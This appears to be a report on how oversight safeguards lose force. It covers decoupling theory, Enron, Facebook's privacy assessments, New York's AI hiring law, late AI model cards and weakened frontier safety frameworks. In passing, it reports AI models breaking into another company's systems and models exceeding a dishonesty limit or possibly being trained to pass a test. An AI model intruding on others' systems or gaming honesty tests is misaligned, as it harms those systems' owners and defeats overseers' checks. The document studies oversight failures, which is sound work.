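Managers have to move people and money, usually for ordinary reasons. A separate safety team can become isolated, so spreading its members across a company may improve the products they work on. An agency with better tools may need fewer inspectors. Treating every cut as sabotage makes it harder to close an office that has stopped being useful.

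One way to tell the difference is to compare a body's capacity with its workload:

share of models tested = (staff × tests per person each year) ÷ models due for testing each year

In an invented example, an institute has 20 testers who each complete two tests a year.

| Situation | Staff | Tests per person | Models due for testing | Share tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 20 | 2 | 40 | 100 per cent |
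| Fewer staff, better tools | 12 | 4 | 40 | 100 per cent |
| The same, with more models | 12 | 4 | 96 | 50 per cent |

Staff numbers or test counts can mislead when used alone. In the second situation, the staffing looks objectionable, but the institute still tests every model. In the third, the number of tests rises from 40 to 48, but half the models now go untested. The formula assumes that the tests are equally thorough, so an institute would also have to publish roughly how long each one took.

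Managers who say that work has moved should be able to name who does it now. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis, did not meet this standard for a time. In November 2025 it said it would transfer its active lawsuits to the Justice Department because its funding was running out. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court*, court records showed no sign of the transfer, and the bureau later received its funding.

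The same dispute shows why an administration might keep an agency running at a minimal level. A lawyer quoted by Bloomberg Law argued that requesting the money helped the government in court, because judges would then have to decide only whether it could shrink an agency "while still keeping it alive in some fashion", not whether it was nullifying a statute. In June 2026, Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* reported that the appeals court had declined to immediately approve a plan to lay off about half of the bureau's remaining staff, and had sent the plan to a trial judge to review first.

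Timing is also useful evidence. A gap of a few weeks between closing one unit and opening another is normal. At the SEC, the inspections were formally reassigned from the first day, so the lack of any finished inspection was a better measure of oversight than the organisation chart. For the privacy board, prompt nominations would have suggested that Trump wanted different members rather than an inactive board.

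The strongest evidence that an oversight body was deliberately denied resources is a record of refused requests, particularly if the resources were available and the person who refused stood to gain from less oversight. In OpenAI's case, the record would need to show what the Superalignment team asked for, what it received and how the company used the chips it didn't give the team. OpenAI's account would be much more convincing if those chips went to other research on controlling advanced AI than if they went to a product launch.

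## Compliance that produces documents but no constraint

An oversight body can have all the staff, money and access it needs and still change nothing if nobody acts on its reports. This is decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal policy and its practice, or between its practice and the policy's purpose.

### How a policy becomes a ceremony

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan concluded that organisations such as schools, hospitals and companies adopt much of their formal structure because outsiders expect it, even when it has little to do with their daily work. A school with certified teachers and an approved curriculum looks like a proper school, so parents and governments support it, although few of them can easily see how much the pupils learn.

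Following all these rules can be burdensome, and different outsiders may expect incompatible things. Organisations cope by keeping their formal structure separate from their actual work. Managers leave goals vague, avoid close inspection and trust colleagues to act in good faith. This can happen without anyone lying. A safety team may sincerely believe in its tests while the people who schedule a launch hardly look at the results.

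Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, added that organisations can influence what counts as compliance with the laws meant to constrain them. The Civil Rights Act of 1964, for example, gave employers little guidance on how to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers promoted as protection against lawsuits. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) examined about a thousand federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether they worked.

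AI safety frameworks have a similar history. Companies invented them in 2023, and California made them a legal requirement two years later. Legislators had good reason to start from what companies were already doing, but the state now judges companies by a kind of document that companies designed.

Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguished two failures in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012). In policy–practice decoupling, an organisation doesn't do what its policy says. In means–ends decoupling, it does what the policy says, but doing so does little to achieve the policy's purpose. Suppose a company promises to test every model for dangerous biological knowledge. Skipping the test would be policy–practice decoupling. Always running the test but releasing the model whatever the result would be means–ends decoupling, because the company would keep its promise without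 making anyone safer.

An inspector who asks for test results can catch a company that skipped the test, but a company that ran a useless test has results to show and passes. Bromley and Powell thought this problem, known as means–ends decoupling, was becoming more common because outsiders were demanding more audits and measurements, which make a policy harder to ignore without making it more useful.

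### Enron's waiver

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001. Its code of conduct barred full-time officers from profiting from any business that dealt with the company, unless the chairman and chief executive decided the arrangement would not harm Enron. In June 1999 the board approved such an exception for the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, so he could run LJM1, a partnership that would do deals with Enron. That October it approved another exception for a larger partnership, LJM2.

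Enron's directors knew about the conflict of interest and set up controls to contain it. The company's chief accounting officer and chief risk officer had to review every deal with the partnerships, and a board committee had to review all the deals once a year. Over the next two years Enron made more than 20 of these deals.

After the scheme became public, it was investigated by a committee of Enron directors chaired by William Powers, dean of the University of Texas law school, who had joined the board for the purpose. The Powers report, published in February 2002, found that the controls had largely failed. Some of the employees who negotiated for Enron against Fastow's partnerships worked for Fastow. The chief accounting officer apparently saw his task mainly as checking that the right people had signed. The board committee responsible for reviewing the deals each year did so briefly and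 did not seriously examine their terms.

In the second half of 1999, Enron sold interests in seven assets to the partnerships, then bought back five of them after the accounting period ended. The partnerships made money every time, even when an asset seemed to have lost value. Fastow personally made at least $30 million from them.

Powers and his colleagues concluded that the board had underestimated the conflict and expected too much of the controls. They also accepted that managers had withheld important information from the directors. A Senate subcommittee was harsher that July, finding that the board had ignored plain warnings.

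Both of the failures that Bromley and Powell describe occurred at Enron. The skimpy reviews were policy–practice decoupling, since the officers and the committee did not do the job the board had given them. The waiver was closer to means–ends decoupling. Enron used the procedure in its own code, and the minutes recorded a rule, a permitted exception and a list of precautions. But the code was meant to stop officers from enriching themselves at the company's expense, and the board had approved an arrangement that allowed one of them to do so.

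### Facebook's privacy assessments

Enron's directors were checking their own company. Facebook had an outside checker, under a government order, and the result was not much better.

In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had told users they could keep information private and then repeatedly shared it or made it public. The FTC's order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and to have an independent professional assess it every two years for 20 years. Facebook hired the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers, which reported for the two years to February 2015, and again for the next two, that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

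In 2014, during the first of those periods, the researcher Aleksandr Kogan used a personality quiz app to collect data from Facebook for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. About 270,000 people installed the app. Facebook later estimated that the data might cover as many as 87 million people, most of them friends of those who had taken the quiz. Facebook learned of the transfer from a newspaper in December 2015, during the second period, and asked for the data to be deleted. Large parts of the public version of that period's assessment are blacked out, so readers can't tell what Facebook told the assessors about the transfer.

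The assessors may have been careful. Until 2015 Facebook let many apps collect information about a user's friends. Kogan broke the rules when he passed the data on, but the platform was designed to let him collect it. Assessors who checked whether Facebook's controls worked as the company described them could therefore give a clean report while the data of millions of people left the site. Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer, argued in a 2018 paper that the FTC's assessments in general relied too heavily on companies' claims about themselves.

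The FTC seems to have drawn the same conclusion. In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty and accept a new order, which requires assessors to gather and test their own evidence rather than rely primarily on what Facebook's managers tell them. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because they thought it left Facebook's incentives to collect data intact.

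The assessments were weak from the start rather than weakened later. There is little sign that they ever constrained Facebook.

An AI company's outside auditor could have the same difficulty. Gallagher argues that the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic wrote to satisfy California's SB 53, defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor checking whether Anthropic had followed it would probably conclude that it had. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, which campaigns for tougher rules, but her point applies to any audit of a standard that the audited company wrote.

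### Scoring the White House commitments

The most detailed study of whether AI companies kept a voluntary pledge is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). Wang, Huang and colleagues divided the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House, starting in July 2023, into 30 yes-or-no indicators. They scored each company only on what it had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

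The average company met 53.3 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest with 25 out of 30, or 83.3 per cent, and Apple lowest with four, or 13.3 per cent. Apple had signed a year later than most of the others.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Their average score was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but its company scores fit the lower figure.)

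A company may score zero here because its security is weak, or because it keeps the details of strong security private to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to protect. Meta, which also scored zero, released the weights of its main models publicly. Only one of the pledge's eight commitments required companies to publish information, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so a company could keep the other seven in full and still score badly.

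High scores can also mislead. The best result, 92.2 per cent, was for helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no models that produce either, and most of those got full marks because they had nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 83.9 per cent.

The scores for sharing information come closest to measuring decoupling:

| Indicator | Companies that met it, out of 16 |
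|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 |
| Shares non-public information with the government | 2 |

All 16 companies met the first indicator by joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the last indicator, through agreements that gave the institute access to their models. Joining takes little effort and is easy to announce, whereas sharing may give a rival or a regulator something it can use. Some companies may have shared more than they disclosed, but Meyer and Rowan would have predicted this gap.

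None of this shows whether the pledge changed anything. The seven companies that signed first scored 69.0 per cent on average, and the eight that signed that September scored 44.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they have done, especially anything they would not have done without the pledge.

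### New York's hiring law

A gap between promise and practice is unsurprising when no one enforces a pledge. New York City's Local Law 144 does have an enforcer, and each violation carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion decisions to have an independent auditor check the tools for racial and gender bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use the tools.

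That autumn, 155 Cornell students searched for these documents as if they were applying for jobs, spending up to half an hour on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024), the resulting study, reported that 18 of the 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Each employer decides for itself whether it does any of these things, so the study does not conclude that about 95 per cent of employers were ignoring the law.

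Two companies might buy the same software to score applicants, who don't see how either company weights the score against other criteria. The first company gives the score a weight of 40 per cent, the interview 30 per cent and the CV 30 per cent. It needs an audit because the score counts for more than any other criterion. The second company also gives the score 40 per cent, but it gives the interview 40 per cent and the CV 20 per cent. Because the score no longer outweighs the interview, the second company can say that the law doesn't apply.

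An employer whose audit or notice researchers can't find may not use a tool of the kind the law covers, or may consider its tool exempt. It may never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It may have emailed the notice to candidates, posted its audit where nobody can find it, or paid for an audit and kept the results to itself. Only some of these are violations, so the researchers could count employers that had complied but not employers that had broken the law. The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance".

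The compliance rate cannot be calculated because the number of employers the law covers is unknown. If all 267 employers with New York jobs used covered tools, the 14 audits would mean that 5 per cent had complied. If only 14 did, the rate could be 100 per cent. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them.

The audits that employers published were suspiciously favourable. They reported 386 impact ratios, each of which is the rate at which a tool favours one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group. If a tool selects 30 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators commonly treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 fell below it. The tools may really have been that fair, but in a companion study, auditors said that many tools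 on the market fall short of 0.8, and several said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

Those clients may have made a rational choice. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a tool's bias figures but doesn't forbid them from using a biased tool. A bad ratio could help an applicant sue under other laws, and the damages might far exceed $547,500, the total of a year of maximum daily fines for one violation. Under a disclosure law of this kind, the employers with the worst results have the strongest reason not to publish, and the vague scope lets them argue that the law doesn't cover them.

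In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law, over the law's first two years. The audit called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the auditors phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

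The department had also reviewed 32 companies itself and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. City officials had not used their own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

All 32 companies the city checked had published an audit, so it had learned nothing about the majority of employers that had not, where the most serious violations would be. Even so, the department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It cited limited resources and agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a way of finding violations without them. Those steps were the most likely to show whether the lack of audits and complaints reflected compliance or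 undetected violations.

### Safety reports that arrive late or not at all

AI companies usually publish a safety report, called a system card or model card, with each important model. The card describes the model's abilities, the tests the company ran and the remaining risks. Outsiders rely on these cards for much of what they know about new models, and several companies have promised governments they will publish them.

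Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had signed pledges on safety reporting in 2023 and 2024. Earlier that year, OpenAI had published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had released Grok 4 in July without a card. xAI published one in August.

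The companies' explanations are revealing:

| Release | What was missing at launch | The company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | A model card | Google had tested the model, and the card was "forthcoming" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | A system card | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| Google's Deep Think update, February 2026 | A published evaluation of the new version | Tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied |
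| OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | A system card of its own | None specific to this model, but OpenAI had said of the earlier o3-pro that it shared o3's underlying model |

Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro in mid-April, after the model's launch. The delay doesn't prove that the tests were late, and Google may well have finished the main ones before the launch. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology called the card "meager" and noted that it lacked key results. He told Fortune that Google might not have finished testing, or might have decided to withhold the results until it released the model to all users, since it still described the model as a "preview". But people were already using the preview, and they had to rely on Google's word in the meantime.

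In each of the other three explanations, the company decided that its product was not the kind that needs a report, much as New York employers decide that their software isn't covered. The explanation for Deep Think looked weaker a week later, when Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model all along.

OpenAI's position on GPT-5.4 Pro is easier to defend. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) report that they ran a biology test on the Pro version of an earlier model by mistake, and that it scored unusually well. They then noticed that OpenAI had published no safety results to compare with theirs. After readers objected, they added a correction saying that a Pro model is probably the ordinary model with extra software that generates several lines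 of reasoning and picks the best. If so, OpenAI could reasonably treat tests of the ordinary model as covering both.

But the extra software can make a system more capable, which is why OpenAI charges more for it. OpenAI recognised this when it released GPT-5, and tested the Pro version separately because the ordinary version was close to the High threshold in biology. It may have done the same for GPT-5.4 Pro without publishing the results. Mahajan and the co-author thought it very unlikely that the model posed a catastrophic risk, but worried that outsiders had no way to check.

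Safety disclosures are especially sparse for AI agents. A review of 30 leading agents found agent-specific system cards for only four, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (February 2026). The developers of 25 disclosed no internal safety test results, and those of 23 gave no data from outside testing. Leon Staufer, who led the review, said that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by reporting on the underlying model. An agent's tools and memory can create dangers that tests of the model alone would miss, so a thorough card for the model can still leave the public knowing little about the agent.

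OpenAI's reports on GPT-6 Astra lacked the risk tiers that the company had promised. They also assessed the model under the Preparedness Framework, which has no assessment for loss of control, according to the Midas Project, as reported by Forlini. Despite their length, the reports gave no rating for this danger, which OpenAI itself was warning about.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required developers to publish a report by the time they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. This should make clearly late reports rarer. Disputes over which releases need a report will probably continue, because a company can still say that an update was not substantial or that a new product is only an old model with better software.

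### When an empty policy becomes a real one

Some researchers think a policy adopted for show can still come to constrain an organisation, because the organisation often has to hire people to look after it, and those people may take it seriously. András Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-communist country that adopted a formula for allocating its budget while officials went on dividing the money as they saw fit. To keep up appearances, the agency recruited staff with the right training. They believed in the formula, and as they became more numerous and influential, the agency began to use it.

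Outsiders can do something similar. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui found that governments often signed human rights treaties without treating their citizens any better. But practices tended to improve in countries with stronger links to international campaign groups. They argued that even an insincere promise gives campaigners something to quote.

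Facebook's 2012 order had a comparable effect. The assessments it required did little for users, but the order allowed the FTC to seek penalties if Facebook broke it. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, so without the order it could hardly have obtained the $5 billion penalty in 2019.

There are signs of this in AI too. Holden Karnofsky's account of how Anthropic's teams came to build the ASL-3 safeguards resembles Tilcsik's story. Outside pressure has more legal force than it did in 2023. The Midas Project's complaints about OpenAI would once have only embarrassed the company, but under SB 53 they can lead to fines. The California Attorney General's November lawsuit also challenges OpenAI's public assurances, accusing the company of "deceptive safety claims", in the words of Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).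 No court has ruled on the lawsuit yet.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds in *Trust but Verify* (2026). Companies know most about their own models, so the law lets them design their safeguards and makes them disclose the evidence, which the government can check. On this view, even a self-serving document is useful if it commits a company to claims that somebody can later test. They add that California still has to build up its capacity to test such claims.

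A written promise is usually better than none, but critics who can only complain tend to get more paperwork. Tilcsik's recruits had more leverage because they controlled part of the budget process, and the FTC had more because it could impose a penalty. By contrast, Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro after two weeks of questions, and there is no sign that the card changed anything about the model.

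It is sometimes hard to tell whether a rule has begun to constrain a company. After releasing a coding model that broke the company's limit on dishonesty, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which according to Gallagher scored 49 per cent against a limit of 50. xAI may have made the model more honest because of the rule, which would mean that a policy it had sidestepped months earlier was starting to work. It may also have trained the model to do well on that particular test. The score fits either explanation, and only xAI's training records could show which is right.

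## Early signs that a safeguard has stopped working, and how far to trust them

Outsiders rarely see anything like xAI's training records, so they must judge most safeguards by indirect signs. Political scientists have the same difficulty with all kinds of gradual change. In 2013 Rocco and Thurston complained that scholars had written a good deal about drift, conversion and layering without giving researchers clear ways to tell them apart in practice. They proposed four indicators: the ambiguity of the original rule, the role of existing structures, the resources of the people seeking change, and the outcome.

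Whether a rule was ambiguous at the start helps to distinguish conversion from drift, because people can reinterpret a vague rule more easily than a precise one. But ambiguity doesn't always weaken a rule, and officials and judges used an unclear phrase in the Civil Rights Act to strengthen it. Precise rules can also lose their effect. xAI got round an exact limit by deciding which models the limit covered.

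The role existing structures played in a change can show whether it was conversion, layering or drift, but not whether it did any harm. The Seoul pledge added to the 2023 White House commitments and left them largely intact, while the Wagner Act lost much of its effect though hardly anything was added to it.

The resources of those who want a safeguard weakened help explain which method they choose. In the 1980s the banks could not get a bill through Congress, but they had the resources to apply to the Federal Reserve. Resources are a less useful indicator for company policies, because the leaders who might want a weaker policy can always rewrite it. They are no help with drift that nobody sought.

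Outcomes are the most direct evidence that a safeguard has been hollowed out, but they usually have several causes. Union membership fell partly because factories closed, and OpenAI slowed its training in August 2026 partly because its models had broken into another company's systems. A good outcome can also mislead if nothing the safeguard was supposed to stop has happened yet.

### Ten signs and where to look for them

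The four indicators are useful to a researcher who already knows that a rule has changed and wants to know how. An early warning has to come from something people can count while the rule is still in force.

| Sign | Measure | Source of data | Mechanism it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decision ever changed | Share of decisions that the safeguard delayed, altered or stopped | Release records, board minutes | Decoupling |
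| Thresholds move as models near them | Time between a test result close to the threshold and a change to it | Test results, dated policy versions | Rewriting, or conversion if only the interpretation changes |
| "Will" becomes "may" | Promises that lost force, compared with those that gained it | Successive versions of the policy | Rewriting |
| No change log | Share of important changes that the owner identifies | The owner's announcement, checked against both texts | Unannounced rewriting |
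| Rising waivers | Waivers and extensions as a share of cases | Agency reports, board minutes | Layering |
| More decisions per reviewer | Decisions divided by reviewers' hours, and how often reviewers overrule the system | Work logs | Drift |
| Vacancies | Empty posts, and days without a head or a quorum | Staff lists, appointments | Withholding |
| Later publication | Days between a release and its safety report | Dates of both | Decoupling |
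| More redaction | Share of the text withheld | Public reports, compared with full ones | Decoupling |
| The decision-maker is also the judge | Share of decisions that somebody independent can overrule | Policies, reporting lines | Conversion or decoupling |

Most of these figures mean little without an earlier figure to compare them with. Three vacancies in an office of 20 could be normal turnover or the start of a decline.

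Some measures can also improve while oversight gets worse. A company that omits a paragraph from a report has a lower redaction rate than one that blacks it out, and an agency that decides a system isn't high-impact doesn't need a waiver for it. The signs also overlap, because a single rewrite that moves a threshold, softens the wording and goes unexplained would count as three signs.

When the people who make a decision also judge whether it complied with the rules, a safeguard could fail without outsiders noticing. That arrangement may have existed from the start, so it is more a reason to look for other signs than a sign of decline.

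### What changes in wording can show

Policy texts are the easiest evidence for outsiders to check. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions of seven companies' safety frameworks, promise by promise. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a promise covered, when it applied or how firmly it bound the company. Of 306 material changes to existing promises, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a promise, removed it or moved it out of the framework.

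Weaker wording is a poor warning sign on its own. Weakenings outnumbered strengthenings in nine of the 12 revisions, so an observer who treated that as proof of hollowing out would find it in most of them. It is more useful to ask which promises lost force and when.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's study of company policies, quotes some of the changes. In February 2025 xAI committed to notifying law enforcement "immediately" in certain situations, but by August it wrote only that it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", so readers could no longer tell who was responsible.

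Google DeepMind also removed a number from one of its thresholds. The earlier version described the danger as AI speeding up AI development substantially, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020 to 2024. The new version referred only to "historical rates". Zhu notes that the company's announcement called its thresholds "sharpened".

xAI's limit on dishonesty has gone as well. In June 2026 the company replaced it with a general promise to apply acceptance criteria to each risk, and it published no account of the revision. Since Grok 4.1 Thinking had come within a point of the limit, the change fits the pattern of a threshold that moves as models approach it. But the new text uses the European term "systemic risk", so xAI may have been rewriting its policy mainly to suit EU rules.

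For the eight revisions that companies did explain, Zhu checked whether a reader of the explanation alone would have learned about each material change:

| How the company's account treated the change | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the change and its direction | 140 | 36 per cent |
| Mentioned the subject, but not what changed or in which direction | 134 | 34 per cent |
| Did not mention it | 118 | 30 per cent |

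A complete change log can accompany a weaker policy. Microsoft, for example, went from discussing improvements to its framework every six months to doing so at least every 12 months, and described this in its change log as "adjusting the update cadence". Meta was more open about a more important change, stating in its log that the measure for high-risk models had gone from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

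Companies apparently mentioned changes that weakened a promise about as often as changes that strengthened one, but described the weakening changes more vaguely. They left 33 per cent of the weakening changes completely unmentioned, compared with 30 per cent of the strengthening ones. They failed to clearly identify 70 per cent of the weakening changes, compared with 52 per cent of the strengthening ones, a wider gap that looks more like concealment but includes changes they mentioned vaguely.

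Even this finding needs caution, because language models did much of the classification and only Zhu checked it by hand. The models' classifications differed most on whether an announcement was clear or vague, and the comparison of weakenings with strengthenings depends on that distinction.

Version numbers can mislead too. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced at the same web address or under the same version label, two of them with material changes. The log in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework describes four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the log against them. Anyone who wants to track a policy should keep dated copies.

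### How much warning the older cases gave

Applied to older safeguards with known outcomes, the ten signs would have given anything from no warning to about ten years of it.

| Safeguard | Sign | Who could see it | Time before failure or repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wagner Act | None of the ten | Nobody | No repeal so far |
| Section 20 of Glass-Steagall | The Federal Reserve raised the revenue limit in 1989 | Anyone who read its orders | Ten years before repeal |
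| Aircraft certification | From 2009, Boeing chose the employees who judged its designs | The public in outline, Boeing and the FAA in detail | Nine years before the first 737 MAX crash |
| SEC supervision of investment banks | Empty posts, and no completed inspections after March 2007 | SEC staff | Up to a year before Bear Stearns collapsed |
| Enron's code of conduct | The board granted waivers in 1999 | Directors and senior managers | Two and a half years before bankruptcy |
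| Facebook's privacy assessments | By 2015, assessors relied heavily on managers' claims | Facebook and its assessors | Four years before the FTC's new order |
| US privacy board | Three seats fell empty in January 2025 | The public | None, since the board lost its quorum at once |

The Wagner Act shows that the list needs an eleventh measure, the share of relevant cases that a rule still reaches. The Act's wording, thresholds and enforcement body could all have stayed the same while the economy moved away from the workplaces it suited. Official figures on union membership gave a rough idea of this share for decades. For an AI law with a computing-power threshold, the equivalent is the share of the most capable models above the threshold, which outsiders can't calculate while companies keep their training figures private.

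Insiders had the best evidence in most of these cases. The public knew that Boeing's employees did certification work, but only Boeing had the 2016 survey in which many of those employees reported undue pressure. The SEC's records showed that inspections had stopped, but the inspector general's report came out after Bear Stearns had collapsed.

A long warning isn't necessarily useful, either. In 1989 a critic of the Federal Reserve could have pointed to the higher limit, but would have had to wait ten years for repeal. The length of the warning also depends on where the count starts, and counting from the first order on section 20 in 1987 adds more than two years.

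All these safeguards are in the table because they failed, lost most of their effect or never had much, so we can't learn from them how often the same signs appear in safeguards that work. Suppose 10 out of 100 safeguards fail, and all 10 showed a certain sign beforehand. If half of the 90 sound ones showed it too, 55 safeguards would have the sign and only 18 per cent of those would fail. Someone who studied only the failures would see the sign in every case and wrongly conclude that any safeguard showing it will fail.

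Early signs can be hard to interpret. In aviation, for example, manufacturers' employees had done certification work for decades, and for most of that time this looked like a sensible use of expertise. A proper test of the signs would record them at the start for a large group of safeguards, then wait to see which safeguards failed. Nobody appears to have done this for AI.

### When a safeguard never acts

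If a safeguard has never stopped anything, critics may say that it is empty and its owner may say that nothing dangerous has come up. Simple probability can show how much the silence is worth. If a sound safeguard should block a share p of releases, and each release is independent of the others, the chance that it blocks none of n releases is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a safeguard should block one release in ten, the chance that it blocks none of 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent, so a run of 20 without a block is suspicious but far from conclusive. If it should block only one in fifty, the chance is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent, so such a run is to be expected.

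How much this should change someone's mind also depends on what they believed beforehand. The third column below is for an observer who initially thought the safeguard was equally likely to be sound or completely ineffective.

| Releases that a sound safeguard should block | Chance of no block in 20 releases | Chance that the safeguard is empty, after 20 releases without a block | Releases without a block before the chance falls below 5 per cent |
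|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 12 per cent | 89 per cent | 29 |
| 1 in 50 | 67 per cent | 60 per cent | 149 |
| 1 in 200 | 90 per cent | 53 per cent | 598 |

A more trusting observer, who initially put the chance of an empty safeguard at only 10 per cent, would end up at 48 per cent in the first row and 14 per cent in the second. Safeguards against catastrophes probably belong nearer the bottom of the table, since those dangers should be rare. A company would have to release models for many years before its silence alone was strong evidence.

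The formula overstates the evidence if the releases are closely related. Twenty products might be variants of five underlying models. If variants of the same model are safe or dangerous together, there are only five separate chances to block something. Even if each has a one-in-ten chance of leading to a block, the chance of seeing no blocks rises to 59 per cent.

A bigger difficulty is that a safeguard can work by deterrence, without blocking anything. Suppose one release in ten would be dangerous if developers ignored the safeguard, but they expect it to be enforced, so they fix four out of five of the dangerous ones before asking for approval. Only one release in fifty then needs blocking. The safeguard has prevented most of the danger, yet it probably won't block any of the first 20 releases. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards may be a real example, if Karnofsky is right that the policy got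 teams to build protections in time for a release that would otherwise have had to wait.

Deterrence happens before the formal decision, so evidence of it would include records of delayed launches, protections that developers added after an early test, and proposals they dropped because they expected a refusal. An absence of blocked releases is much more worrying if there are no such records either.

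An absence of alarms can also mean that nobody was able to see the problem. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it happened. The absence of alarms during that week reflected the limits of the company's monitoring, so it was not evidence of how its models were behaving.

### False alarms

Sometimes an apparent change never happened. In September 2026, an automated tracker recorded a change to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, then withdrew the record a month later. ConductAtlas' *Artifact of a Superseded Extractor* (2026) explains that the two copies the tracker had compared contained the same text. Its software had treated things like page titles and navigation links as part of the policy.

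Real changes can also have innocent explanations, such as a company learning that an old rule didn't work. Naver, a South Korean technology company, used to aim for quarterly evaluations of its AI systems, or earlier ones if performance had risen sixfold. It later replaced this schedule with assessments before and after launch, with separate criteria for how and where people would use a system. Zhu counts this as a weakening, which is fair because the fixed schedule disappeared. But performance is only a rough guide to danger, and an assessment of actual use may catch more. Whether Naver learned something or just gave itself more freedom depends on what the new assessments find.

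Simplifying a safeguard can look much like weakening it. OpenAI removed the two lowest risk levels from its framework, which made little practical difference but eliminated a way to follow a model's progress. A useful check is to take a past case and ask whether the old and new texts would have led to different decisions. If they wouldn't, the shorter text has probably lost little.

A company may also do more than its policy requires, so the policy is not always a reliable guide to its conduct. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed a training run even though it had already dropped its promise to pause.

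Finally, the danger may never have arisen. Even then, exercises can provide some evidence. NVIDIA's framework, for example, commits the company to regular safety drills, which could show whether people know what to do in an emergency.

Waddan and colleagues suggest examining three things before concluding that a policy has drifted: comparable outcomes elsewhere, later reforms meant to repair the damage, and the period the study covers. Google DeepMind's framework shows why the last two matter. Its September 2025 revision weakened 17 existing promises and strengthened seven, while the next revision weakened six and strengthened ten. A critic who stopped after the September revision would have described a steady decline. Even so, the company's account of the later revision clearly identified eight of the ten improvements and none of the six weakenings.

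### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, sign by sign

OpenAI's framework is a good test because it is still in force and its hardest case came in 2026. The signs were mixed in early December.

| Sign | Is it present? | What outsiders cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| No decision ever changed | No, since OpenAI delayed Astra | Whether the framework changed earlier releases |
| Thresholds move as models near them | Not so far, but OpenAI is rewriting the framework | The draft |
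| "Will" becomes "may" | Yes, in the 2025 revision | Whether practice weakened as well |
| No change log | Partly, since the log had gaps | Why OpenAI left some changes out |
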